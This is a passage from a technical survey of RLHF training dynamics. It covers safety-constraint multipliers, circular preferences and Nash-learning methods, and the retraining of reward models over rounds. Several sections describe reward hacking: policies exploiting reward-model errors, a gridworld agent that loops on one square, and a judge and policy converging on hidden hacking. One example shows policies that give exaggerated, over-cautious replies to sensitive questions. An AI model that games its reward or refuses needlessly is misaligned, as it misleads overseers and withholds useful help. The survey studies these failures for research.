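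Raising K_I alone also made the swings in cost smaller and faster until they disappeared, which seems to contradict the condition 0.21s < β. But at the highest setting, the instability had moved from the cost to the multiplier, which jumped between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off. The policy breaks its limits if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if the multiplier reacts too aggressively.

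*CSPO* (2026) points out that PID control adds more settings to tune. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several limits at once, only a narrow range of settings, around K_I = 0.001, held the policy near its limits fairly steadily. The robustness found with one limit may therefore not carry over to a language model with separate limits on harm, privacy violations and refusals.

A related method, the *augmented Lagrangian*, adds a penalty on the squared violation to the policy's objective. *SPPID* (2026) shows that PID control of the multiplier produces the same family of dynamics. In *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which sets limits for individual training examples, the augmented Lagrangian stayed stable with multiplier step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. Its best setting reduced the average violation among the worst cases from 3.54 to 2.50.

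### Finding the multiplier before training the policy

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) avoids the feedback loop by finding the multiplier before training the policy. For any fixed multiplier λ, the best policy follows the usual formula for training with a KL penalty, with the reward r replaced by r + λg, where g is the safety score shifted so that the safety limit is zero. Substituting this formula into the objective leaves a convex function of λ alone. The method minimises that function and then trains the policy once with the resulting λ held fixed, so the policy and multiplier cannot cycle.

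The calculated multiplier has to be accurate. In the two-response problem, the correct multiplier is 1, which gives p = 0.30. A multiplier of 0.9 gives p = 0.76, and a multiplier of 1.1 gives p = 0.05. With a KL penalty this weak, a small error in the scores can turn a compromise into a policy that mostly answers or almost always refuses. Li and colleagues also object that a network may not be able to reach the ideal policy given by the formula. If so, the multiplier calculated for that policy may be wrong for the trained one, and no later update corrects it.

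*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. A plain fixed weight is just as sensitive to error. In the two-response problem, a weight of exactly 1 takes the policy to the limit without oscillation, but a developer would have to know that value in advance.

### Training the policy almost to the end each time

A *multi-shot* method trains the policy nearly to its best response for the current multiplier before each update to the multiplier. This removes the interference between two half-finished updates, but every change to the multiplier requires another long training run.

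It doesn't remove oscillation either. Near the solution of the two-response problem, raising λ by 0.01 lowers the best p by about 0.042, which is 0.21/β times as much. One update with step s therefore multiplies the multiplier's deviation by

1 − 0.21s/β.

At β = 0.05 and s = 0.6, this factor is −1.52, so the multiplier overshoots the solution by more with each update. The overshoot stops growing once p alternates between about 0.54 and 0.06. Small deviations die out only if s is below 0.48, twice the bound for simultaneous updates. At s = 0.2, each update leaves 16 per cent of the error.

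Solving the policy problem almost completely can thus replace slow circling with abrupt switching. A developer who saved one model after each long run would see the assistant alternate between permissive and cautious, even though every run had converged.

### Training runs with language models

There is little direct evidence about multipliers in ordinary language-model training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends *Safe RLHF* to models that also take images, uses the same logarithmic update and moving-average cost estimate. Its multiplier therefore has the same uneven reaction speed and delay, but whether these cause lasting swings depends on the step sizes and how much the costs vary.

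*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports a different failure in models that process images and text. It sets one limit on harmful responses and another on refusals, each with its own multiplier. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt. An automatic scorer estimates how often the model refuses, and in one test it overstated the rate by 16 percentage points.

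If a scorer overstates a rate by b and the multiplier settles at an intermediate value, the true rate ends up b below the intended limit. With a limit of 10 per cent and an overstatement of 16 points, the true rate would have to be −6 per cent, which is impossible, so the multiplier would rise until it hit its cap. In the experiment, the refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 even though the model wrongly refused only 2 per cent of the time. The rate of harmful responses on held-out prompts was 7.6 per cent, only slightly lower than the 8.9 per cent with standard GRPO.

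Damping can't correct this error, because the multiplier is responding correctly to a wrong measurement. A proportional term or an optimistic update would only help the multiplier settle at the wrong value. A steady multiplier is therefore weak evidence that a model stays within its safety limit unless the developer also checks the scorer's average against independent judgements.

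## Preferences that run in a circle

Reward and cost models turn comparisons into scores, and scores always produce a ranking. But a group's choices may not fit any ranking, even if each person's choices do. Suppose three people compare a brief answer (A), a detailed answer (B) and a cautious answer (C) to the same medical question.

| Person | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
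| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. Preferences that run in a circle like this are *intransitive*. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example with the same structure and propose training the policy on the comparisons themselves instead of on a score.

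A reward model trained on such data still produces scores, but they depend on the mix of responses in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward model correctly predicts each response's average win rate against the training responses, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. Suppose each majority is 80 per cent, and the policy that generated the training responses produced A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each. Against that mixture, C wins 71 per cent of comparisons, A 50 and B 29, so the reward model ranks C first. If the policy had mostly produced C, the reward model would have ranked B first.

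### How common circles are

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with language models. The papers on training with intransitive preferences mostly cite older psychology research, including a 1969 study by Amos Tversky, and interpret it differently. Munos and colleagues describe whether individual people choose in circles as a long-standing research question, while Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write that real human judgements are often circular. Neither paper reports how often people or AI judges choose in circles when they compare chatbot responses.

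To measure how often a judge's preferences run in a circle, researchers could show the judge all three pairs from many sets of three responses and count the circles. A judge who flipped a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25 per cent of the time (2 of the 8 possible outcomes), so the researchers would need to repeat each comparison to separate real circles from noise.

Researchers testing for circular preferences would also need to show the judge each pair in both orders. Tiapkin and colleagues did this with a 27-billion-parameter judge, and its verdict changed with the order in about 40 per cent of cases. A judge that always picks the first answer will seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the pairs are shown in those orders. The 40 per cent therefore measures inconsistency, and the rate of true circles could be much lower.

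Munos and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that circles were uncommon in one set of human comparisons of summaries. They trained a reward model and a *preference model* of the same size on these comparisons. A preference model reads both responses together and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent circles. Its best test accuracy was about 78 per cent, compared with 76 for the reward model. The gap would probably be wider if circles were common.

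Win rates between trained models are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues call their AI judge non-transitive because one model beat another head to head but did slightly worse against the starting model than the other did. That result doesn't fit a single score per model, but it isn't a circle, because the models can still be put in order. The results of Munos and colleagues contain a circle. A model trained with ordinary RLHF beat one trained by self-play in 51.1 per cent of comparisons, the self-play model beat a third model in 51.2 per cent, and the third beat the RLHF model in 51.0 per cent. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so chance could easily explain the circle.

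One response can be best even when preferences between models do run in a circle. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the responses are numbers and the higher number always wins. One policy picks evenly from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third just as often, and so does the third against the first. Yet 9 is the best number, and training could settle on it.

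### The preference game

In *Nash learning from human feedback*, two policies answer the same prompts and a judge chooses between their answers. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the share of comparisons that policy π wins against π′, averaged over prompts and responses. The goal is the policy

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Since each policy can copy the other, the value of this game is one half. The solution therefore wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, and it exists even if every individual response loses to some other response. When both policies use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

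In the example with 80 per cent majorities, the solution is to use each style a third of the time. Every style then wins 50 per cent of comparisons against that mixture, because it ties with itself, wins 80 per cent against one of the other styles and wins 20 per cent against the other. With unequal majorities, each style's share in a three-way circle is proportional to the margin between the other two.

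Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture can suit a divided population better than the response with the highest score. In their example, three groups of people each have one strong preference and are otherwise indifferent, and their preferences form a circle. If one group makes up 30.3 per cent of the population and the others 34.8 per cent each, a policy that maximises the score without a KL penalty always gives the same response. If that group grows to 36.3 per cent and the others shrink equally, the policy switches entirely to another response. The solution of the game changes only from a mixture of the three responses with shares of 34.8, 34.8 and 30.3 per cent to one with shares of 31.8, 31.8 and 36.3 per cent.

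But with a mixture, a user who asks the same question three times may get three different kinds of answer. That may be acceptable if the answers differ only in tone, but less so if one contains dangerous instructions and another is a refusal. Any errors in the judge also carry over into the solution.

### Why self-play moves outwards

The simplest way to look for the solution is *self-play*, in which the policy competes against itself. (This differs from training an attacker against a defender, who have different tasks.) After each comparison with the current policy, every style's log-weight rises in proportion to its win rate:

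new log-weight = old log-weight + η × win rate against the current policy.

The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. If the policy uses A too much, C has the highest win rate and becomes more common. Once C is too common, B starts to win, and then A again.

With η = 1, the eigenvalues near the even mixture are 1 ± 0.173i. Their magnitude is √1.03, or about 1.015, so the policy's distance from the even mixture grows by about 1.5 per cent a step. The policy circles the mixture about every 37 steps, and each circuit is about 72 per cent wider than the last. A policy that starts 1 percentage point away is almost 9 points away after four circuits.

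As in the xy game, smaller steps only slow the growth. At η = 0.1 a circuit takes about 363 steps and widens the circle by about 6 per cent. The growth also continues far from the centre, where the eigenvalues no longer apply. At every step, the KL divergence from the even mixture to the policy changes by

log( average of e^(η(w − 1/2)) ),

where w is the win rate of a style drawn from the current policy. The average of w is always 1/2, because the policy is playing itself. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average inside the logarithm can't be below 1, and the divergence never falls. It stops growing only if all the styles in use have the same win rate, which happens at the even mixture itself or when the policy uses only one style.

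In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) tested several published methods on a similar game with majorities of 90, 90 and 80 per cent. One of these, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), resembles DPO but uses a squared loss that doesn't assume an underlying score. When they repeated IPO with fresh comparisons each time, it followed the self-play update and cycled. Another method, SPPO, cycled in much the same way.

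Repeated DPO jumped more sharply between nearly pure styles. Each time, it settled on almost a single response, which another response then beat in the next comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, a policy that followed this pattern exactly would go from A to C to B and back to A.

### A pull towards the reference model

A KL penalty can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. If the penalty has weight β and the reference policy is π₀, the update becomes

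new log π = (1 − ηβ) log π + ηβ log π₀ + η × win rate,

again followed by scaling. If the reference is the even mixture and η = 1, the size of the eigenvalues is √((1 − β)² + 0.03). This is below 1 once β exceeds about 0.015. For smaller steps the threshold is roughly 0.015η, so even a weak penalty is enough if the steps are small.

A real reference model is unlikely to match the game's solution, so the penalty moves the point where training settles. The table uses a reference that writes A 50 per cent of the time and B and C 25 per cent each. The last column gives the highest win rate of any single style against the final policy.

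| Weight β | Steps to halve the distance | Final shares of A, B, C (%) | Best win rate against it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 143 | 33.5 / 31.7 / 34.8 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 37 / 26 / 37 | 53.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 46 / 22 / 32 | 57.1 |

A stronger penalty makes training settle much faster, but on a policy that is easier to beat. At β = 0.3, a rival that always wrote cautious answers would beat it 57 per cent of the time. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off. A developer may still want some penalty, since it also discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the judge.

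### Methods that keep the reference fixed

*Nash-MD*, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, changes the opponent. The policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference, formed by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling. With step sizes that shrink over time, the KL divergence from the penalised game's solution to the policy after T steps is at most

8/(β²(T + 1)).

This bound applies to the last iterate and, unlike some guarantees for related methods, doesn't depend on how unlikely the reference model makes any response. But it is loose when β is small. With the β = 0.008 and 10,000 steps that Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound is 12.5. They also replaced the exact update with ordinary gradient steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the three-style example with an even reference and η = 1, Nash-MD behaves almost like self-play with the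 same penalty: it needs β above 0.0147, while self-play needs β above 0.0151.

Zhou and colleagues' *extragradient preference optimisation* (EGPO) uses the same lookahead in this game that makes the xy game converge. It takes a trial self-play step, then goes back and updates the original policy using win rates against the trial policy. In the three-style example with η = 1 and no penalty, the distance from the even mixture shrinks by about 1.5 per cent a step instead of growing by that amount.

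With exact updates, EGPO's error in the penalised game is multiplied by at most 1 − ηβ at each step. Noise in the win rates leaves some error but doesn't slow this rate. A small enough β brings the policy as close as desired to the solution of the original game. However, the theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. This limit is about 1/7 for three styles, but a language model has so many possible responses that it is practically zero.

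EGPO's practical version takes ordinary gradient steps on a form of the IPO loss, so it doesn't have to solve a complete training problem at each step. Other methods approximate that solution, and their proofs often ignore the approximation. EGPO's theory requires responses sampled uniformly from all possible ones, most of which would be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by sampling at a high temperature from the ten most likely tokens at each position.

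Tiapkin and colleagues analysed self-play for policies with adjustable weights, such as neural networks. Their proof of convergence requires

βm ≥ G²,

where G limits how fast response probabilities change with the weights and m measures how steep the objective is away from its best value. They don't know whether training really becomes unstable below this limit or whether the condition only reflects their method of proof. In the three-style example, where each probability can change freely, the necessary penalty goes to zero with the step size. That suggests the limit isn't fundamental there, but it doesn't settle the matter for networks.

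Their experiments don't settle the question either. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.01, the gap to the solution rose and fell during training for self-play, EGPO and their own method, though the last two followed steadier paths. The gap can therefore grow at times even as training spirals in toward the solution.

Their method, *Nash Prox*, keeps the KL pull towards the reference and adds another towards a recent copy of the policy. In the theoretical version, training almost completely solves the game with both pulls, updates the copy and repeats. The error shrinks geometrically with each update of the copy, down to a level set by how accurately training solves each game. The proof no longer needs the condition on β. In the practical version, the copy's weights are a moving average of the policy's. Because the pull towards the reference remains, the final policy still has the bias shown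 in the table.

### Moving the reference

COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) remove the bias by updating the reference itself. They solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference, and solve the game again. In the three-style example with β = 0.1, the shares of A, B and C change as follows:

| Reference updates | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
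| 1 | 37 | 26 | 37 |
| 2 | 31 | 31 | 37 |
| 3 | 31 | 34 | 34 |

Each update roughly halves the policy's distance to the even mixture and moves it about a sixth of the way around that mixture, so the policy spirals inwards.

Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's last iterate converges to a solution of the original game if training solves each penalised game exactly. The KL divergence from the solution to the policy never increases from one iteration to the next. The theorem gives no overall convergence rate, and it assumes that some solution gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. This assumption is hard to justify because a language model can produce many responses that a good policy never would.

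MPO updates the reference at fixed intervals, because it is hard to tell when training has solved the current game. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy converges geometrically within each interval and eventually converges to the original game's solution. With either method, after several updates nothing ties the policy to the model it started from. A fixed reference would limit the damage if the policy exploited errors in the judge.

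### Turning the average into the last iterate

Self-play's average policy approaches the solution when the steps are small, even while its last iterate circles. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a simple way to use this. Each player runs a learning algorithm internally but plays the average of all the strategies it has produced so far. The algorithm still needs the win rates it would have seen against the opponent's latest internal strategy. The player can calculate them, because win rates against a mixture are averages of win rates against its parts:

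latest win rates = t × observed win rates − sum of the earlier calculated win rates.

The internal algorithm therefore follows the same path as before, but the strategy played is now the average. With optimistic updates, the incentive to deviate after T rounds is at most proportional to (log N)/T, where N is the number of responses. For two players and three styles, it is at most 4.4/T, or 0.44 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. Because this bound grows only logarithmically with N, it is far less sensitive to the number of responses than EGPO's limit on the step size.

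With this method, the developer must still run every past language model or train a new one to imitate the average policy. The calculation also requires a game in which win rates combine linearly, and a KL penalty breaks that requirement. If each player sees only the result for the response it tried, the guaranteed rate drops to about T^(−1/5), so reducing the bound to a tenth of its size takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

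### Tests with language models

The circles described so far come from small games in which researchers chose the preferences. The experiments with language models compare final win rates, and none of them shows a repeating cycle. In the table, online IPO is a form of self-play.

| Method | Model | Judge in training | Judge in testing | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | T5X-L | T5X-XL, 3 billion parameters | PaLM 2 Large | 59.2% against self-play, 59.8% against RLHF |
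| COMAL | Qwen2-1.5B | 8-billion-parameter model | the same | 55.9% against repeated IPO |
| MPO | Gemma-2B | Gemma-2B | GPT-4o | 79.5% against the starting model, with 9.6% losses |
| EGPO | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B | the same | 56–58% against online IPO, 53–56% against Nash-MD |
| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-27B | 56.3% against online IPO, 53.4% against online DPO |

The Nash-MD figure is for an opponent blend with a 12.5 per cent weight on the reference. Munos and colleagues also trained a policy only against the fixed starting model. It beat that model in 94.3 per cent of comparisons but lost to the self-play policy in 78.9 per cent. A high win rate against one opponent can therefore hide weaknesses against others. Munos and colleagues say their experiments show how to apply the approach, not that one method is superior.

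COMAL's experiment is the longest, at up to 42 iterations of about 10,000 prompts each. Repeated IPO improved quickly at first, then fell behind as its responses rapidly grew longer, which looks more like drift or exploitation than cycling. Self-play with a fixed reference began to decline after 30 iterations, while COMAL kept improving until the 36th.

COMAL narrowly beat the better version of self-play with a fixed reference, with a win rate of 51.3 per cent. The two shared their first 12 iterations. After that, COMAL updated its reference, but Liu and colleagues also made its learning steps smaller for stability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference.

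Wang and colleagues first tested MPO on safety because it is a single, well-defined quality. The win rate against the starting model rose from 51.8 to 69.9 and then 79.5 per cent over three rounds. Updating the reference gave better results than keeping it fixed. But preferences are less likely to run in a circle when judges look at only one quality, and three rounds leave little time for a cycle to appear. In a broader test with Llama-3-8B, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95 over four rounds.

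Most of these comparisons would miss a cycle if one occurred. In the three-style example, every policy wins exactly 50 per cent against the even mixture, so the win rate against that mixture stays flat while the policy cycles. Comparing only the best checkpoints, as Zhou and colleagues did, also leaves out what happened between them.

A better test would compare checkpoints from the same run with each other. In the example with a 37-step circuit, a checkpoint beats the one from 12 steps earlier, loses to the one from 24 steps earlier, and roughly ties with the one from 37 steps earlier. If the model were steadily improving, the checkpoint would beat all three.

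Comparisons with methods that assume a score are more informative about how much circular preferences matter in practice. The RLHF model of Munos and colleagues did about as well as self-play, winning 51.1 per cent of comparisons against it. In the experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues, online DPO beat online IPO in 52.8 per cent of comparisons, although online DPO has no guarantee when preferences run in a circle. The methods used different settings, so these results can't rule out circular preferences. But if such preferences had dominated the judges' choices, methods that can't represent them would probably have done worse.

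## Retraining the reward model round after round

Many developers run RLHF in rounds, replacing the reward model each time with one trained on comparisons of the latest policy's responses.

### Why one reward model is not enough

A reward model learns from responses from an early policy, usually the policy straight after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more common, including kinds that the early policy almost never produced. The reward model has little basis for scoring these, and training reinforces those with scores that are too high. Researchers call this *reward model overoptimisation*.

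Anthropic reported an example in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Many of its early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. These policies scored very well on harmlessness but weren't very useful.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model generally can't match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best match for the responses in its data. The best match for the current policy's responses is usually different, so more comparisons of the early policy's responses don't necessarily help.

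*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates how much extra rounds help. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. If training covers this distance in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the predicted true score is

d (a − b log d + b log k),

where a and b are constants fitted to experiments, and a larger reward model stands in for human judges. Take a = 1 and b = 0.3. With one round, the score peaks at d ≈ 10, a KL of about 106, and then falls. At d = 20 it is 2.0 after one round, 6.2 with two, 8.6 with three and 10.3 with four, so each extra round adds less. The formula assumes that a and b are the same in every round, which leaves no room for old errors to return.

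Anthropic was already working in rounds, which *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as weekly. Crowdworkers compared responses from the best policies so far. The researchers added these comparisons to the existing ones, then trained new reward models and policies. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected responses from several training snapshots at once.

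They also tested whether the newer comparisons helped only because they added more data. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used the same number, with a third from the original dataset, a third comparing responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and a third comparing responses from later policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

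### How an old error can return

Over several rounds, the reward model's errors may shrink, old errors may return once the developer drops the comparisons that corrected them, or training may damage the policy in ways that later rounds can't repair. A small example can produce all three outcomes.

Suppose the ideal answer is 400 words long and the early policy's answers average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 60. Let x be an answer's length minus the ideal, in hundreds of words, and let its true score be −x²/2. The reward model can't represent this curve because it can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per hundred words. If the answers in its data have an average x of m, the best-fitting slope is about −m. The early policy's answers average 100 words too short, so m = −1 and the reward model learns that every extra hundred words is worth 1 point. This is roughly right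 at 300 words but wrong above 400, where extra words lower the true score.

Each round restarts the policy from the early one and trains it with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.3. The best policy under this penalty shifts the average length, in hundreds of words, by

(0.6²/0.3) × slope = 1.2 × slope.

The first round therefore takes the average from 300 words to 420. What happens next depends on which comparisons the developer keeps.

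| Round | Average length, latest comparisons only | Average length, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 420 | 420 |
| 2 | 276 | 348 |
| 3 | 449 | 353 |
| 4 | 241 | 354 |
| 5 | 490 | 354 |

If each reward model is trained on only the latest comparisons, the second is trained on answers that are mostly too long and learns to penalise length. The policy restarts at 300 words, and its answers get even shorter. The third reward model is trained on only those short answers, so it has the same error as the first. Each round multiplies the deviation from about 355 words by −1.2, so the swings grow. If each reward model is trained on all the comparisons so far, each new batch changes the slope less than the one before, and the length settles near 355 words. It stays short of 400 because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards its starting point.

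A stronger penalty also stops the swings. The multiplier is −0.36/β, so the swings die out for any β above 0.36, even if the developer keeps only the latest comparisons.

Continuing each round from the previous policy can do lasting damage. The shift in average length is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so if earlier training has reduced the standard deviation from 60 words to 6, the same slope moves the average only a hundredth as far. The policy then barely responds to a corrected reward model, and its answers are so similar that comparing them gives the next reward model little information about length.

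*Llama 2* (2023) describes a related case, in which Meta's chat model lost a skill between rounds. Meta collected comparisons every week and trained five successive versions of the model. Up to the third version, it trained each one to imitate the highest-scoring answers sampled from the version before. The third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported that this fixed the problem, though it gave no figures.

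Meta kept about 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the reward models' training data throughout and added its own as they came in. Each new version also started again from the base model. Despite both precautions, rhyming got worse once, because the policy imitated answers from a single earlier version. It recovered after a change of method, so this was forgetting followed by repair, with no sign of a cycle.

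### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the closest study of these choices. The policy was a small language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in a further comparison. The study used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true score.

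In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps, testing the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. They ran each arrangement for four rounds with eight random seeds, except the one that restarted the policy and kept only the latest comparisons and reward model, which had four seeds.

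In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy's KL from its starting point passed about 200, and it ended below zero. At a KL of 200, the logarithm of π/π₀ averages 200 over a whole response. Over 256 tokens, the maximum response length, this makes each token the policy writes about 2.2 times as likely as before. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it subtracted just 0.02 points at that distance and barely damped the policy's movement.

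Later rounds went much better when the policy restarted from its first checkpoint. The true score then stayed positive even at high KL, no matter which comparisons the researchers kept.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds | Best, especially at a KL of 50 to 200 |
| | A fixed-size sample from all rounds | Much better than one round, slightly better than the latest only |
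| | Latest round only | Much better than one round |
| Start of each round's policy | First checkpoint | Most reliable |
| | Partway between the previous round's start and end | Improved on average, but badly damaged runs did not recover |
| | Previous round's final policy | Did not recover |

Keeping all comparisons lets the reward model retain old corrections and also gives it four times as much data by the fourth round. The fixed-size sample separates these effects because it includes old corrections without adding data. Training on that sample worked only slightly better than training on the latest comparisons alone, so most of the advantage of keeping all comparisons probably came from the amount of data. The return of old errors seems to have been a minor problem here.

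Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With 70 million parameters, averaging scores or weights did not clearly improve on using the latest reward model. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close by the fourth round to the results of keeping all the comparisons.

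For most arrangements, gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers a possible reason for the plateau. It finds that the best achievable performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may use. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.9 to 8.3, which raises the ceiling by about 10 per cent. The second thousand alone provides half of that. The law counts comparisons without regard to which policy wrote the responses, so it applies only loosely to training in rounds.

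The policies that continued from where the previous round ended overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted each round, using the same rule for choosing comparisons, improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, as in the example with the narrowed spread. Restarting avoids this, but it discards the previous round's policy training and may limit how much the policy can gain.

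### How much four rounds can reveal about cycling

A two-round cycle, like the one in the length example, would make the true score alternate between better and worse. Four rounds are enough to detect that pattern, but the restarted policies improved instead. A six-round cycle would not have been detectable in that time.

The scores could also miss a cycle in the policy's behaviour. If one round's policy exploits a preference for long answers and the next exploits a preference for flattery, both may get the same true score. Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility that rounds only repeat overoptimisation in different forms, but they measured scores and KL, not which errors each policy exploited. Detecting a cycle would require reading responses from each round or scoring them with the reward models from other rounds. If an old error had returned, an early reward model would again give the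 latest policy unusually high scores.

The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, also made cycling less likely than it might be with human judges. It gives each response a score, so it can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, and the way it scores never changes.

A reward model is *performatively stable* if training a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's responses gives the same reward model. In a data loop, this is the compromise. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point at a geometric rate, provided the reward model's loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a limited change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues note in an appendix that reinforcement learning generally violates the second condition. In the length example, that condition fails when β is below 0.36.

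*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a longer run outside the laboratory, in which a conversational model went through 15 successive versions between January 2024 and April 2025 with sustained gains in user engagement. This is some evidence against large swings in engagement, but a developer who responds to problems between versions can also stop a cycle before it repeats. Steady scores also do not guarantee a good outcome. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a regularly updated judge can converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

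### A gridworld where performance fell and rose

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, saw performance fall and rise again as new preferences arrived. In one of their tests, an agent moves around a gridworld, a small grid of squares, and has 100 steps to water as many tomatoes as possible. It waters a tomato the first time it enters the tomato's square.

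Their version of online RLHF collected 361 simulated preferences per round, each comparing two of the agent's routes. It trained five reward models and collected preferences on the pairs of routes where the models' predictions differed most. As more preferences came in, the agent's true score fell in some rounds and rose again in later ones.

The researchers traced the cause of one bad policy, which appeared after about 1,800 preferences, or five rounds. In many of the pairs collected by then, the preferred route had more visits to tomato squares. The reward model therefore learned to give points for every entry into a tomato square, even though only the first entry waters the plant. Training against this reward produced an agent that stayed at a single tomato.

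Suppose one 100-step route waters ten tomatoes and spends its other steps walking between them, while another stays at one tomato throughout. At 1 point per entry, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, the learned reward gives the first route 10 points and the second about 100. The true scores are 10 and 1. The two rewards are the same for routes that never return to a tomato, so the mistake had little effect until the agent learned to exploit it.

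Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the recovery in less detail. Presumably the next batch of preferences ranked looping routes below routes that watered more tomatoes, so the new reward model stopped favouring loops. The policy's behaviour thus determines which of the reward model's errors are found.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute these falls to small changes in the reward causing large changes in the policy. Keeping old data does not prevent this, because a slightly different reward can make a completely different route the best one. Every round retrained the reward models from scratch on all the preferences so far, and the gridworld agent restarted from random weights, so neither dropped data nor a damaged policy can explain the falls.

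The set of preferences only grows, so the system never returns exactly to an earlier state. The pattern looks more like a series of separate mistakes, each exposed and then corrected, than a repeating cycle. Chance may also have contributed, since the preference labels were random draws and the averages cover only three seeds. If the preferences are consistent, the falls should become rarer as more data are collected, but the agent can still find a new loophole late in training.

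In the same gridworld, another method got stuck instead. It started from a faulty hand-written reward, which also gave points for visiting a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered, and learned a correction from preferences. The first policy headed for the sprinkler. Its routes that happened to pass more tomatoes were preferred, so the reward for those few squares went up and the next policy went the same way. It never visited the rest of the grid, so the reward model could not learn about the tomatoes there from preferences.

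The researchers' own method, *preference-based reward repair*, avoided both problems in this test and performed much more steadily than the alternatives. It also corrects a hand-written reward, but it compares the current policy's routes with those of a fixed reference policy, and it mainly lowers rewards that are too high instead of raising others. Under strong assumptions, including noise-free preferences, a theorem guarantees that whenever the policy is the same for two rounds running, it is at least as good as the reference. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy ever stops changing.

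### Updating after every batch

A developer can update the reward model and the policy after every small batch of comparisons instead of working in long rounds. *CoRe* (2026) does something similar for video generators by continually refitting the reward model to the generator's current samples. Frequent updates give the policy less time to exploit an outdated reward model, but the developer then continues from the latest policy instead of restarting.

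Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report that earlier online methods of this kind improve for several batches and then collapse. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and batches of 64 prompts, and simulated the human choices with a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse results than preventing it.

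Their solution changes one number in the policy's update. Let p be the reward model's estimate of the chance that a response beats its rival. The usual update changes the response's log-probability in proportion to

p − 1/2.

The algorithm uses every pair in both orders, so the two signals cancel. If p is 0.7 for the better response, its signal is +0.2 and its rival's is −0.2. The *affirmative nudge* adds a small positive number ε to both:

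p − 1/2 + ε.

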